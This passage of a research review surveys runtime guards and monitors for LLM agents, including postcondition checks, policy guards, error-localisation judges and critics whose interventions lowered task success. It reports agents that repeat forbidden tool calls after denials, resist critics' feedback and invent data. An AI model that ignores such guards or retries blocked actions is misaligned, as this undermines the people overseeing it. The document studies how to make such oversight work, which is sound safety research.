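*Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (Wright, Tsay and colleagues, 2026) provides similar checks as separate components that developers can add to an agent. One component first applies fixed rules to a proposed call, checking, for example, that the tool exists and the arguments have the right type. LLM judges then assess whether the call makes sense. On simulated airline tasks, this component raised GPT-4o's success rate from 47.0% to 48.5%, and the share of tasks it completed in all four runs from 26% to 30%. These figures are consistent with a test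 of 50 tasks run four times each, in which case the gains are three more successful runs and two more tasks that succeed every time.

Another component uses an LLM to compare each tool response with the user's request and judge whether the tool accomplished the request fully, partly or not at all. This is useful because a web service may report success while the text of its response reads "Service under maintenance". On database questions, the check nearly doubled one measure of success, and the agent needed fewer steps. It should work well when the failure is visible in the text, but not when a table is cut off with no sign that data is missing.

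### When an action succeeds but returns an error

Suppose an agent makes a payment and the bank carries it out, but the confirmation times out. The agent receives an error even though the payment succeeded, and if it tries again, it pays twice.

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, handle this with a small program around each tool. For each action, a developer writes a postcondition, a test of what must be true if the action worked. For an invoice, the row must exist and contain the right invoice number and amount. After an ambiguous response, the program waits briefly and then tests the postcondition:

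- If it holds, the program reports success without repeating the action.
- If it does not hold, the program repeats the action.
- If the result is unclear, the program waits and tests again, as long as it has attempts left.

Each attempt also includes an idempotency key, a label that lets a service detect a repeated request and carry it out only once. Not all services support these keys.

Mansoor and colleagues tested the program with a small Gemini model on two simulated tasks, with 25 runs per condition. At the highest fault rate, the program raised the success rate for activating a customer account from 64% to 100% and cut the share of runs with duplicate actions from 72% to 20%. On the invoice task, it cut that share from 76% to 20%, while success was already 96% without it. The success measure seems not to account for some duplicates, since the guarded agent activated the account in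 every run but duplicated an action in a fifth of them.

The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the unguarded agent had instructions to retry without checking. Without those instructions, it might sometimes have checked first. The checks can also be wrong if the outside system updates slowly, because the program then reads the old state, treats the action as failed and repeats it.

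In a separate test, Mansoor and colleagues compared three methods. Retrying blindly had a success rate of about 58% and a duplicate rate of about 42%, checking without ever retrying had rates of about 80% and 20%, and checking before a retry had rates of about 72% and 28%. Checking therefore accounts for most of the benefit. The difference between the two checking methods may be due to chance, but a retry does create another opportunity for error.

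The program accepts a reported success without testing it, so it would miss the false confirmations in He and colleagues' experiment unless it also tested the postcondition after every change. That test would get new evidence from the outside system, whereas AWorld's guard and the Monitor's final checks depend on what the agent has already read.

### Monitoring claims between agents

When agents work together, one agent's wrong conclusion can become another's starting point. In *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring*, Sakib and Das (2026) propose comparing the agents' reasoning before they settle on an answer. They define the distance between two explanations as 1 minus their similarity in meaning. A large distance suggests the agents rely on different evidence or assumptions, so at least one of them may be wrong.

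In one set of experiments, two small models, Phi-3 and Gemma 2, answered multiple-choice questions independently, then each revised its answer after reading the other's reasoning. Phi-3's accuracy on cybersecurity questions rose from 60.3% to 93.1%, as it corrected 20 wrong answers and changed one right answer to a wrong one. On networking questions, Phi-3's accuracy rose from 83.7% to 91.8%, but Gemma 2's fell from 90.8% to 89.8%.

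Gemma 2 alone scored 87.9% on the cybersecurity questions, so Phi-3 could have achieved most of its gain by copying Gemma's answers, though the combined answers were slightly better than either model's own. The research questions concern the exchange of reasoning, not whether the distance predicts errors, so the study offers little evidence that the distance would work as an alarm. The models also used no tools. Two agents that had read the same truncated file would probably give similar explanations, so the distance between them would be small.

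### Corrective directives compared with hard blocks

*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compares directives and blocks most directly. The rules for its simulated customer-service tasks are written in Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs. A policy guard checks every proposed tool call and stops those that break a rule. In one version, the agent learns only that the call did not run. In the other, it also learns which rule the call broke and gets a hint, such as to ask the customer for confirmation.

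Five Qwen models succeeded on 72.7% of the tasks without a guard, 68.9% with a guard that issued denials without feedback, and 70.9% with one that issued denials with feedback. Only the drop without feedback is statistically significant, and the difference between the two kinds of denial could be due to chance.

Feedback most clearly changed what agents did next. Agents often repeated the same forbidden call without it, and adding it cut the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719. It also raised the share of denied actions that agents later carried out properly, after meeting the missing requirement, from 5.5% to 9.1%. This share can't come close to 100% because the rules rightly forbid many of the actions altogether.

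The largest model did worse with feedback (71.2%) than with bare denials (75.9%). Sankar and colleagues looked at the 43 tasks it solved only with bare denials. In 35 of the 43 failed runs with feedback, the guard never denied anything, so the feedback can't have caused those failures. Each task ran only once per version, so differences of a few points can easily be due to chance.

A guard can also correct the call itself. Sankar and colleagues' software looks for a similar call and proves that the rules allow it. It succeeded for 88 of 252 denials caused by a wrong argument value, typically in 2 milliseconds. Most of these changes switched a refund to the original payment method. The software ran only on recorded denials, so its effect on live runs is unknown. In 22 cases, the agent had later made the same change by itself, and it went on to complete the task in 16 of them.

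A guard agent's directives work only if the agent follows them. *CAST* (2026), which trains models to criticise tool calls, found that agents without its training resisted feedback more, and that the best amount of checking depended on the agent. Its critics flagged 33.2% of actions, all of which an agent would revise if it followed every objection.

A directive seems the better default for steps that the agent can undo, because the agent can still recover from a mistaken objection. But an agent that ignores a warning about a payment or a deletion may do permanent damage. Naik and colleagues' approach, two rounds of feedback followed by a block and a human decision, suits such actions if somebody is available to respond.

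### The cost in extra calls

The guards differ greatly in how much work they add:

| Guard | When it runs | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| AWorld's guard | When the agent calls it | Not reported |
| The Monitor | After an error and at the final answer | 6.4 LLM calls per run, compared with 11 agent steps |
| Naik and colleagues | Before every tool step | 3 LLM calls per step, and more after each revision |
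| Mansoor and colleagues | After an ambiguous response | A read of the outside system, usually without an LLM |
| Sankar and colleagues | Before every tool call | Compiled rules, without an LLM |

The Monitor raised the share of correct runs by 10.7 percentage points and made about 60 calls for each additional correct run. Naik and colleagues' scenarios require 1,177 rounds of tool calls in total. If the agent takes the expected route, their three checks add at least 3,500 calls, or about 126 for each of the net 28 runs gained.

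Monitor calls can cost much more than the agent's own because they all go to Sonnet 4.6, even when the agent is an 8-billion-parameter model. A user might do better to spend the money on a stronger agent. The short instruction never to invent data cut fabrication by 3.6 points without any extra calls, more than half of the Monitor's 6.5-point reduction, but it did not increase correct answers.

Running code before any LLM also reduces the number of LLM calls. The Monitor needs at most one LLM call to check the final answer, so at least 5.4 of its 6.4 calls per run come from supervising the steps after an error.

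## Tests of whether a model can find the mistake in a run

A guard that tells an agent what to fix has to identify what went wrong, and usually where. *Fine-MFA* (Zhao, Gu et al., 2026) describes a reimbursement task in which the agent misread a grade of B on a worksheet as an A at step 26. At step 75 it therefore applied the full allowance instead of 80%, and at step 83 it entered too high an amount.

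Detecting this failure means noticing that something in the run is wrong. Locating it means tracing the amount back to step 26, and repairing it means getting the right amount entered. A guard may do one of these and not the others. A budget check might show that the amount is too high without showing why. If the guard flags only step 83, an agent still working from a grade of A will probably calculate the same amount again. But an agent that starts over may read the grade correctly and repair the failure without anyone locating the error.

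A mistake is hard to locate partly because later steps inherit it. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that these steps can look more faulty than the one where the error began, so a method that scores each step separately tends to identify one of them as the source. Here, the wrong allowance at step 75 is easier to notice than one misread letter at step 26.

### Early tests of self-correction

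By 2023, several teams had reported that language models improved their answers by reviewing them. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced some of these gains to the test setup. A program compared each answer with the correct one and ended the review as soon as they matched, so a right answer could never become wrong. With this help, GPT-4's score on grade-school mathematics rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. Without it, the score fell to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. One round of review without this help also cut GPT-3.5's score on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge from 75.8% to 38.1%.

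The models could often produce a better answer when something else found the mistake. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) then tested finding a mistake separately from correcting it. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words, and marked the first mistake in each. GPT-4 was the best of five models at finding that mistake, with 52.9% accuracy.

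In the correction test, PaLM 2 was told where its mistake was, then rewrote that step and continued from there. This corrected 18 to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle, compared with 5 to 22% when the model restarted from a random step.

Tyen and colleagues also simulated less reliable locators. On most puzzles, the share of wrong answers corrected exceeded the share of right answers spoiled once the locator was right about 60 to 70% of the time. Whether this raises overall accuracy depends on how accurate the model already is, because a model that is nearly always right has far more right answers that can be spoiled. On one puzzle, they calculate that even perfect locations would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 68.6%, but lower it from 99% to 92.8%.

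### Whose mistake is it?

Later work suggests that models sometimes fail to correct mistakes they can recognise. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. On average, 14 open models without reasoning training were 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the error was in their own text. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this gap.

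This seems to favour a separate guard, which reads the agent's mistakes as somebody else's, but Tsui planted most of the errors. When the models received errors that they had really made and left uncorrected, presented as the user's, they caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. A guard with the same knowledge as the agent may therefore add little.

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, found that open models often corrected errors planted in their own reasoning. Training probably explains some of the variation. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in training data and found that a typical example for ordinary chat models contained none, while typical examples in two collections for reasoning models contained 30 and 170. Current reasoning models should therefore be better at reconsidering their work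 than the models of 2023. Locating an error can still be hard. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to find the first error in a student's solution even when given the correct solution.

### The TRAVERSE benchmark

Agent runs are much longer than these puzzles. To test whether models can find the first mistake in them, Rahman and colleagues selected 1,423 runs (885 failed and 538 correct), with 44,341 steps in total, from the collection they had used to study how agents fail. The labels also come from that study. Two annotators marked the first mistake, and a third person settled disagreements (kappa of 0.73 for the position). Annotators of the biology runs also saw suggestions from language models, which may have influenced their labels.

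Six models then acted as judges. Each received the task, the whole run and a definition of an error, and had to name the first wrong step or say that there was none. The table shows the results for software and computer-use runs. The rates for correct runs are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Judge | Software: failed runs flagged | Correct runs flagged | First mistake found | Computer use: failed runs flagged | Correct runs flagged | First mistake found |
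|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 48% | 26.8% | 97% | 70% | 29.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 55% | 21.9% | 98% | 79% | 32.3% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 74% | 54% | 19.1% | 84% | 62% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 66% | 39% | 17.9% | 92% | 72% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 34% | 12.1% | 93% | 58% | 32.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% | 17% | 7.2% | 92% | 51% | 24.6% |

No judge found the exact step in even a third of the failed runs, but GPT-5.5 was within three steps of the first mistake in 49% of the software runs and 54% of the computer-use runs. If a guard restores an earlier state based on a guess that is three steps too early, the agent only has to repeat some work. If the guess is three steps too late, the mistake stays in place.

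On software runs, GPT-5.5 caught most failures but also flagged more than half of the correct runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 raised fewer false alarms but missed two thirds of the failures. Claude's low score for locating mistakes is mostly due to these missed failures, because a judge that sees no mistake can't name the step where it happened. In the 97 failed runs Claude flagged, it found the exact step 23% of the time, close to GPT-5.5's 27% for the runs it flagged. Claude was less cautious on computer-use runs, where it flagged half of the correct ones.

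Rahman and colleagues conclude from F1 scores that detecting a failure is far easier than locating it. F1 combines the share of failures that a judge catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The best scores were 69.9% for software runs and 88.2% for computer-use runs, but so many runs had failed that flagging every one would have scored 67.5% and 85.7%. Only GPT-5.5 beat this baseline on software runs. The judges did show skill on the short biology runs, where GPT-5.5 scored 80.0% and flagging everything would have scored about 54%.

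### Longer runs and newer models

The best judge found the exact step where the mistake occurred in 63.2% of the failed biology runs, which average about 12 steps, compared with 26.8% of the failed software runs, which average 28 steps. The tasks also differ, and a guess is more likely to be right when there are fewer steps to choose from. Qi and colleagues also found lower accuracy on longer runs across several benchmarks. All the existing methods they tested fell from 35–50% accuracy on short runs to below 15% on the longest.

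The accuracy of their own method, TRAJDEBUG, declined less. TRAJDEBUG keeps the current step in full, shortens distant ones, and records an error only if it can quote both the wrong statement and the text that contradicts it. It then discards errors that the agent later repaired. This raised one Qwen model's average accuracy across seven sets of runs from 25.7% to 34.1%. On software runs averaging 120 steps, TRAJDEBUG's accuracy was 24.4%, still much better than guessing.

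Zhao and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 270 failed runs in which agents operated computers or acted in simulated physical environments. They scored how well each model located the mistake from 0 to 100, with partial credit for near misses. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 27.8 when they read the whole run at once. With tools to search the record and inspect the screenshots, their best scores rose to 39.8 and 36.3. GPT-5.6 Sol's overall gain from the Codex tools came mainly from returning a diagnosis for more runs, as the quality of its diagnoses hardly improved.

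The judges' explanations were more convincing than accurate. With the Codex tools, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 75.7 for supporting its diagnosis with evidence but 35.6 for naming the right kind of error. A guard that quotes real lines from the record may still blame the wrong step.

### When a high score means little

Training might produce a better judge, but a trained judge can also learn to rely on cues other than the mistake itself. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 runs of an agent in a text game, each with one planted error. Without special training, GPT-4.1 found the error in 58.8% of runs and the newer Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2%. A simple classifier that looked at the words of one step at a time found it in every run. The classifier couldn't compare steps, so it must have relied on how the planted errors were worded.

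Two small language models trained on the same labels found the error in at least 99.7% of runs, but they had mostly learned to notice where the agent's written reasoning stopped, which in these runs happened to be at the planted error. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the trained models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while GPT-4.1's fell by 4 and Claude Sonnet 5's by 9.

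### How Scout learned to judge runs

Scout is a 4-billion-parameter verifier built on a small Qwen reasoning model. Rahman and colleagues trained it on 1,904 labelled software and computer-use runs. The labels showed which steps were wrong but not why, so the researchers gave them to Gemini 3 Flash, had it write an explanation for every step, and kept only the explanations whose verdicts matched the labels. They first trained Scout to imitate these explanations.

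It then wrote its own analyses and received a reward for accurate ones. The obvious reward would be the average of two rates: the share of correct steps it accepts and the share of wrong steps it catches. But about 91% of the steps in the training data are correct, and a judge that accepts everything would still score (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. For failed runs, Rahman and colleagues multiplied the two rates instead, which gives that judge 1 × 0 = 0. The full reward is

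*r* = 0.7 × (step score) + 0.3 × (1 if the verdict on the whole run is right, otherwise 0)

For a correct run, the step score is 1 if Scout accepts every step and 0 otherwise. The last term gives Scout something to learn from before it can find any individual mistakes.

Rahman and colleagues report that Scout located first mistakes better than the much larger judges on 258 runs kept out of its training, and that this skill carried over to biology runs. The paper's tables of location scores cover only the six large judges, so the size of Scout's lead is unclear. Some of the lead may come from learning what these particular annotators count as a first mistake. The errors in TRAVERSE arose naturally, so they lack the wording that gives away planted errors, and the biology result suggests that Scout learned more than patterns specific to two benchmarks.

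### Choosing among finished runs

The clearest figures for Scout come from a different task, choosing among an agent's several attempts at the same problem. Scout estimates how likely each finished run is to be correct, and the user keeps the run with the highest estimate. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, this gave a success rate of 90.2%, compared with 81.8% for a single run by Claude Opus 4.6. On SWE-bench Verified, the corresponding rates were 78.0% and 75.6%. With 16 attempts per biology task, success rose from 50.1% to 53.2%.

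The gain on Terminal-Bench is substantial, about 7 or 8 of its 89 tasks. Scout also chose better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reached 84.3%, and Gemini 3 Flash, which reached 80.9%. Gemini 3 Flash's result was slightly worse than that of one run by Claude. But Scout had trained on other runs from Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench, so it may have already seen some of the tasks.

The gain on SWE-bench is less impressive. Scout's selection solved 78.0% of the 500 tasks, only six tasks more than a single run of Gemini 3.5 Flash, which solved 76.8%. The candidate runs came from *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026). They succeeded 76.1% of the time on average, and a perfect selector would have reached 84.4%, so Scout achieved less than a quarter of the possible gain. That paper's own verifier reached 78.2% without any training. It prompts an existing model for a score and averages over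 all the scores the model is likely to give, which makes ties between runs much rarer.

Choosing among finished runs differs from correcting a run in progress because the selector only has to rank a good run above a bad one, without knowing where a run went wrong or how to fix it. If it wrongly rejects one good run, it may still choose another. But it can't help if every attempt failed, and the user has to pay for all the attempts. The attempts must also have no lasting effects. An agent can use this method to write a program, but not to make a payment, because discarding an attempt doesn't reverse the payment.

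### From a correct diagnosis to a repair

Agents often fail to recover even when given a correct diagnosis. Zhao and colleagues gave five models the human-checked location and type of the error in each of 270 failed runs, and the models recovered in 24 to 38% of cases. Adding the supporting evidence and the path by which the error spread raised the average only from 30.9% to 31.9%. Some of these runs might also have succeeded on a second attempt without any diagnosis.

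Repair was easier in Qi and colleagues' tests, in which an agent repeated each failed task with a diagnosis in its instructions. Success rose from 78% to 90% on airline tasks, from 84.2% to 95.6% on retail tasks and from 72% to 81% on software tasks. Diagnoses from simply asking a model to find the critical error produced nearly the same results (88%, 93.9% and 80%), so the more accurate diagnoses added little. As in the setup that Huang and colleagues criticised, only failed tasks got a second attempt, so no success could become a failure.

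In a fairer test, Qi and colleagues collected diagnoses from a third of the tasks and gave them to the agent as general advice for the rest. The agent solved 148 of 176 new tasks with the advice and 138 without it. Finding mistakes after a run has failed may therefore help the agent in future runs.

### What a live guard can't see

*AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2026) distinguishes judging a finished run from guarding a live one. A judge looking for the cause of a known failure can read the whole record and can assume it contains a mistake. A live guard has only the steps so far. After each one, it must either let the run continue or raise an alarm, before it is clear whether the next step will expose the mistake, correct it or make it irrelevant.

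A guard that decides at every step also has many chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly objects to 2% of good steps, it will interrupt about 45% of flawless 30-step runs (1 − 0.98^30 ≈ 0.45). Tyen and colleagues saw this effect in their puzzles, where models that checked each step separately were much more likely to report a mistake in a flawless solution. *PrefixGuard* (2026) warns only when its risk estimate passes a threshold, and raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays warnings. A critic's interruptions can do harm even when it predicts failure well.

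*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) found one advantage to reading a run piece by piece. Judges located the faulty step better this way than when they read the whole run at once, because they had trouble finding details in a long text.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter live guard that located errors more accurately than GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on their data, but about two thirds of the failures in their test set contain planted errors. Xu and Gao did not test this guard, but they trained a simpler detector on the same collection. Its first alarm named the right step in 77.8% of the runs with planted errors and 30.9% of those with natural ones. GPT-4.1, without training, scored 48.1% on planted errors and 54.5% on natural ones. Results on planted errors are a poor guide to how well a trained guard will work in ordinary use.

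### What it can do instead

Unlike a judge of old records, a live guard can still check the environment. In the reimbursement example, it could reopen the worksheet and compare the grade with the agent's notes before the agent applies the allowance. It could likewise reread a changed booking or get an independent row count for the revenue table, and none of these checks requires predicting whether the run will fail.

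Checking each important result when it arrives also makes errors much easier to locate. If the guard compares the grade with the worksheet at step 26, it doesn't have to search 83 steps for the source of a wrong amount. This works only for facts that the guard checks and can look up. A poor plan, for example, may not conflict with anything in the environment until much later.

Users can supply outside evidence too. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a user's complaint, such as a correction to a wrong value, and traces it back through the earlier steps. On runs from a telecommunications company's agents, this improved F1 by 9.6% and the share of root causes found by 32.5%, relative to the best other method. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the complaints, because the methods also differ in other ways. Even so, a complaint means the guard doesn't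 have to detect that something is wrong, and in a long conversation it can arrive in time to act on it.

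## Trials in which correcting an agent mid-run did harm

A guard that intervenes during a run has to act on a prediction of how the run will end. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested a critic that predicted failure very accurately, yet acting on its predictions cut one agent's success rate by 26 percentage points.

### What an AUROC of 0.94 means

The critic is a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters that estimates during a run how likely the run is to fail. Vasudev and colleagues trained it on 7,636 steps from runs on HotPotQA and GAIA. They labelled each step only with whether its run eventually succeeded, so the critic was not trained to identify which step was wrong or why.

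On tasks held out of training, its AUROC was 0.94, meaning it rated a randomly chosen example from a failed run as riskier than one from a successful run 94% of the time.

A predictor can score this well just by recognising hard tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, in which an agent attempts two software tasks ten times each and solves one nine times and the other once. A predictor that assigns a risk of 0.1 to every run of the first task and 0.9 to every run of the second has an AUROC of 0.90 without looking at any run. It can't distinguish good runs from bad runs of the same task, which a guard needs to do.

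On one large collection of coding runs, a predictor of this kind scored 0.945 overall but exactly 0.5, no better than guessing, when comparing runs of the same task. Monitors that did read the early part of a run scored only about 0.50 to 0.55 on that comparison.

Nobody has tested Vasudev and colleagues' critic in this way, but one of their own experiments suggests the same weakness. The critic's choice of when to intervene was hardly better than chance. Qwen-3-8B answered 57% of HotPotQA questions correctly without interventions, 51% with the critic, and 49% with interventions at random steps, made about as often as the critic's.

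Gurram had a similar result with a monitor that withholds answers it flags as unreliable. With three open models, 30 to 45% of the withheld answers were wrong, compared with 43 to 55% of all answers. With Qwen2.5-7B, 29.9% of the answers the monitor let through were right, compared with 44.7% of the agent's answers without the monitor.

### Undoing an action or adding a warning

In some runs, when the critic put the risk of failure above 60%, the program undid the agent's last action, restored the environment and let the agent try again. In others, it let the action stand and added a message saying that the critic predicted failure and the agent should reconsider. Each run allowed at most 15 actions and three interventions. Vasudev and colleagues tried both methods with the critic's raw probabilities and with probabilities calibrated to correct for its overconfidence.

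These are the success rates, in percent. Ranges cover the raw and calibrated versions.

| Benchmark | Agent | No critic | Undo | Warn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (100 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 53.3–54.7 | 49.7–51.3 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 68.7–70.3 | 66.7–67.3 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.0 | 34.7–36.7 |
| GAIA (30 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 12.2–14.5 | 8.9–10.0 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 23.3–27.8 | 23.3–31.1 |
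| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 13.3–16.7 | 12.2–14.4 |
| ALFWorld (202 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 6.9–7.9 | 7.8–8.6 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 15.0–15.8 | 13.4–15.3 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 15.8–16.6 | 15.3–16.5 |

No version helped any agent on HotPotQA or GAIA, and MiniMax's losses are far too large to be due to chance. The best result is Qwen's gain of 2.8 points on ALFWorld, about six more tasks per pass. Its p-value is 0.014, but it is the best of four versions, and the paper's correction for multiple comparisons would require 0.0125. Vasudev and colleagues treat the gain as evidence only of the effect's direction.

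On HotPotQA, every run that the interventions spoiled would otherwise have ended correctly within two steps. For example, Qwen immediately identified which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The critic objected, so the agent ran a search, and the critic objected to that too. The agent ran out of steps without giving the answer. With MiniMax, the share of HotPotQA runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

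The harm on HotPotQA therefore comes from interrupting agents that already had the answer, and it may not be a good guide to how guards affect runs of 50 steps. Vasudev and colleagues recommend not intervening in the first two steps. When they waited until after step 5, Qwen's score on HotPotQA was 53%, still below 57%. On ALFWorld, intervening only late gave 4.3% with undoing and 5.8% with warnings, so waiting also removed the gain.

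They partly attribute GLM's resilience to calibration, which cut interventions from 2.5 to 0.73 per task. But GLM's performance on HotPotQA also did not drop when the uncalibrated critic undid its actions, so the model itself must be less affected by interruptions.

### When intervening pays

Suppose that the agent alone fails on a share p of tasks. The guard rescues a share r of those failures, its recovery rate, and ruins a share d of the successes, its disruption rate. (This r has nothing to do with per-step reliability, for which the formula r^H uses the same letter.) Rescued runs then make up p·r of all tasks and ruined runs make up (1 − p)·d, so

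change in success = p·r − (1 − p)·d

This is positive when p·r + p·d is greater than d, which means that

p > d/(r + d)

In one pass through the 100 HotPotQA questions, Qwen got 58 right without the critic. With the critic, 7 of the 42 failures became successes (r = 0.17) and 11 of the 58 successes became failures (d = 0.19), which puts the threshold at 0.53. Qwen's failure rate without the critic was 0.42, below the threshold, and it got four fewer questions right with the critic.

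If the agent fails only 10% of the time, r must be more than nine times d for the guard to help overall. Naik and colleagues' guard easily met this requirement. Its reported r of 19.9% and d of 0.5% mean that it helps overall whenever the agent fails more than about 2% of the time.

A reviewer with a good ratio of benefit to harm can still lower an agent's accuracy if the agent is usually right. In *Reinforced Agent*, Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh (2026) tested a reviewer that checks tool calls before they run. They report that it corrected 36.8% of the agent's errors and spoiled 11.7% of its correct responses, a benefit-to-risk ratio of about 3 to 1. For an agent that is right 90% of the time, those rates would lower accuracy by about 7 points. The agent they tested was right about that often, and its accuracy rose slightly with the reviewer, so the two percentages can't be what the paper says they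 are.

The whole-task results are easier to interpret. On τ²-bench, the reviewer raised average success from 48.7% to 55.8%. All of the gain came from the telecom tasks, which rose from 41.2% to 64.0%, while the airline and retail tasks fell by 1.3 and 0.3 points. Evidently, the same guard can help the same agent in one domain and have no effect, or do slight harm, in another.

Vasudev and colleagues write that their rule correctly predicts the direction of every effect. It must do so on the data that supplied the rates, because the formula subtracts ruined runs from rescued ones, which is equivalent to comparing the two success rates. The rule makes a real prediction only when someone measures r and d on one set of tasks and applies them to another.

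### The 50-task pilot

In the proposed test, the operator runs 50 to 100 tasks with and without the guard, estimates the three rates, and deploys the guard only if p is above the threshold by a safe margin.

For Qwen on ALFWorld, the pilot gave p = 0.89, r = 0.12 and d = 0.56, so

threshold = 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56) ≈ 0.82

change in success = 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 ≈ 0.045

The interventions caused more than half of the runs that would have succeeded to fail, but still raised the success rate by about 4.5 points because so few runs would have succeeded without them.

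The pilot used very few runs. Its rates are consistent with 150 runs (50 tasks, three times each) in which the agent succeeded 16 times without the critic. In that case, the interventions would have turned 16 failures into successes and 9 successes into failures. If the interventions had no effect and outcomes varied from run to run, a split at least this favourable would occur about 11% of the time.

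In the full evaluation, undoing actions helped, as the pilot's rates predicted, but by much less. The agent now failed on 94% of tasks, so those rates predict a gain of about 8 points, but the actual gain was 1 to 2 points. Even on one benchmark, r and d were not stable enough to forecast how much a guard would help. Vasudev and colleagues think transferring them to a different domain would be unreliable.

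A pilot of this size is more useful for catching large drops in performance. A drop like MiniMax's on HotPotQA would take an agent from 32 successes in 50 to 19, which an operator would easily notice.

The operator should also run the unguarded agent twice, because r and d otherwise include ordinary variation between runs.

### The ceiling for perfect prediction

Vasudev and colleagues also trained critics with 14 billion parameters, but none had a higher overall AUROC than the small one. They then calculated the gain if the program undid actions only in runs that were going to fail. Disruption would be zero and the gain would be p·r, which on HotPotQA came to 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax.

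Qwen failed on 43% of the questions, so a gain of 7.7 points means that undoing actions fixed only about 18% of its failures. Better prediction protects good runs without helping the agent repair bad ones. Always picking the better of two finished runs would have added 6.7 to 11.0 points, but it would have required a complete second run.

This ceiling applies to undoing an action, and a guard that gave the agent useful information could have a higher recovery rate. Vasudev and colleagues tried to provide such information by replacing the standard warning with a short explanation written by the agent's own model. Qwen's score on HotPotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its 57% without a critic, and MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. But the explanation contained no new evidence, because the critic had supplied only a probability of failure and the model had to guess what might be wrong.

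### Rejecting evidence with nothing to replace it

Even when a guard correctly identifies a bad tool output, its intervention can do harm or achieve little. Zhang and colleagues tried two simple repairs on HotPotQA, with 30%, 50% or 70% of the search results corrupted. The first, a prompt warning the agent that its tools might be unreliable, raised F1 by 2.9 to 5.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B and by 1.4 to 4.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B.

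The second was to repeat each query, with a program drawing two results independently and comparing their words. If at least half of all the distinct words appeared in both, the agent received the result. Otherwise it received a message that there were no results. In the tests with Qwen, this filter never let a corrupted result through.

| Change in F1 from repeated queries | 30% corrupted | 50% corrupted | 70% corrupted |
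|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.5 | +3.6 | +5.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.7 | −3.3 | −4.8 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute these results to the agent's fallback after a rejection, which was mostly to answer from memory. Their matched comparison of clean, shuffled and missing evidence gives a rough estimate of how much a rejection can help or hurt. Qwen scored 18 points higher with no evidence than with shuffled evidence, but 22 points lower than with clean evidence. For Llama, the gain was only 3 points and the loss was 36. A filter for Llama would need to remove about 13 bad results for every good one it discarded to break even.

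This filter discarded many good results. With Qwen, it accepted 51%, 23% and 8% of results at the three corruption levels, close to the chance that two independent results are both clean (49%, 25% and 9%). At 50% corruption, it therefore discarded more than half of the clean evidence. Each of these losses did more harm because the fallback was weak, but a filter that kept more clean evidence would probably have helped more.

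Zhang and colleagues also divided the questions by whether Qwen could usually answer them without tools. At 70% corruption, the filter raised success by 27.8 points on the 72 questions Qwen could usually answer and lowered it by 2.7 points on the other 220. The gain is clear, but the drop could be due to chance. The researchers call this directional evidence because the results did not consistently meet the standard they had set in advance.

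Repeating a query exposes a fault only if the fault changes between calls. It would not catch the study's faulty calculator, which returned the same wrong numbers every time, and it could miss a truncated file read.

### Why other guards did better

Several guards, including the Monitor, did raise task success. Compared with Vasudev and colleagues' critic, they tended to report what was wrong, check the work against tool outputs or test results, and act on runs that already contained a fault. The studies used different agents and tasks, so this comparison can only suggest why the results differed.

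Only the first of these differences has had a direct test. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RIPPLE*, restarted a coding agent from the same points in its runs and changed only the critique in its context:

| Critique | Recovered | Broke tests that had passed |
|---|---|---|
| Full diagnosis | 62.9% | 2.4% |
| Generic, same length and style | 42.0% | 6.1% |
| None | 39.8% | 6.8% |
| Fluent but pointing the wrong way | 25.6% | 18.9% |

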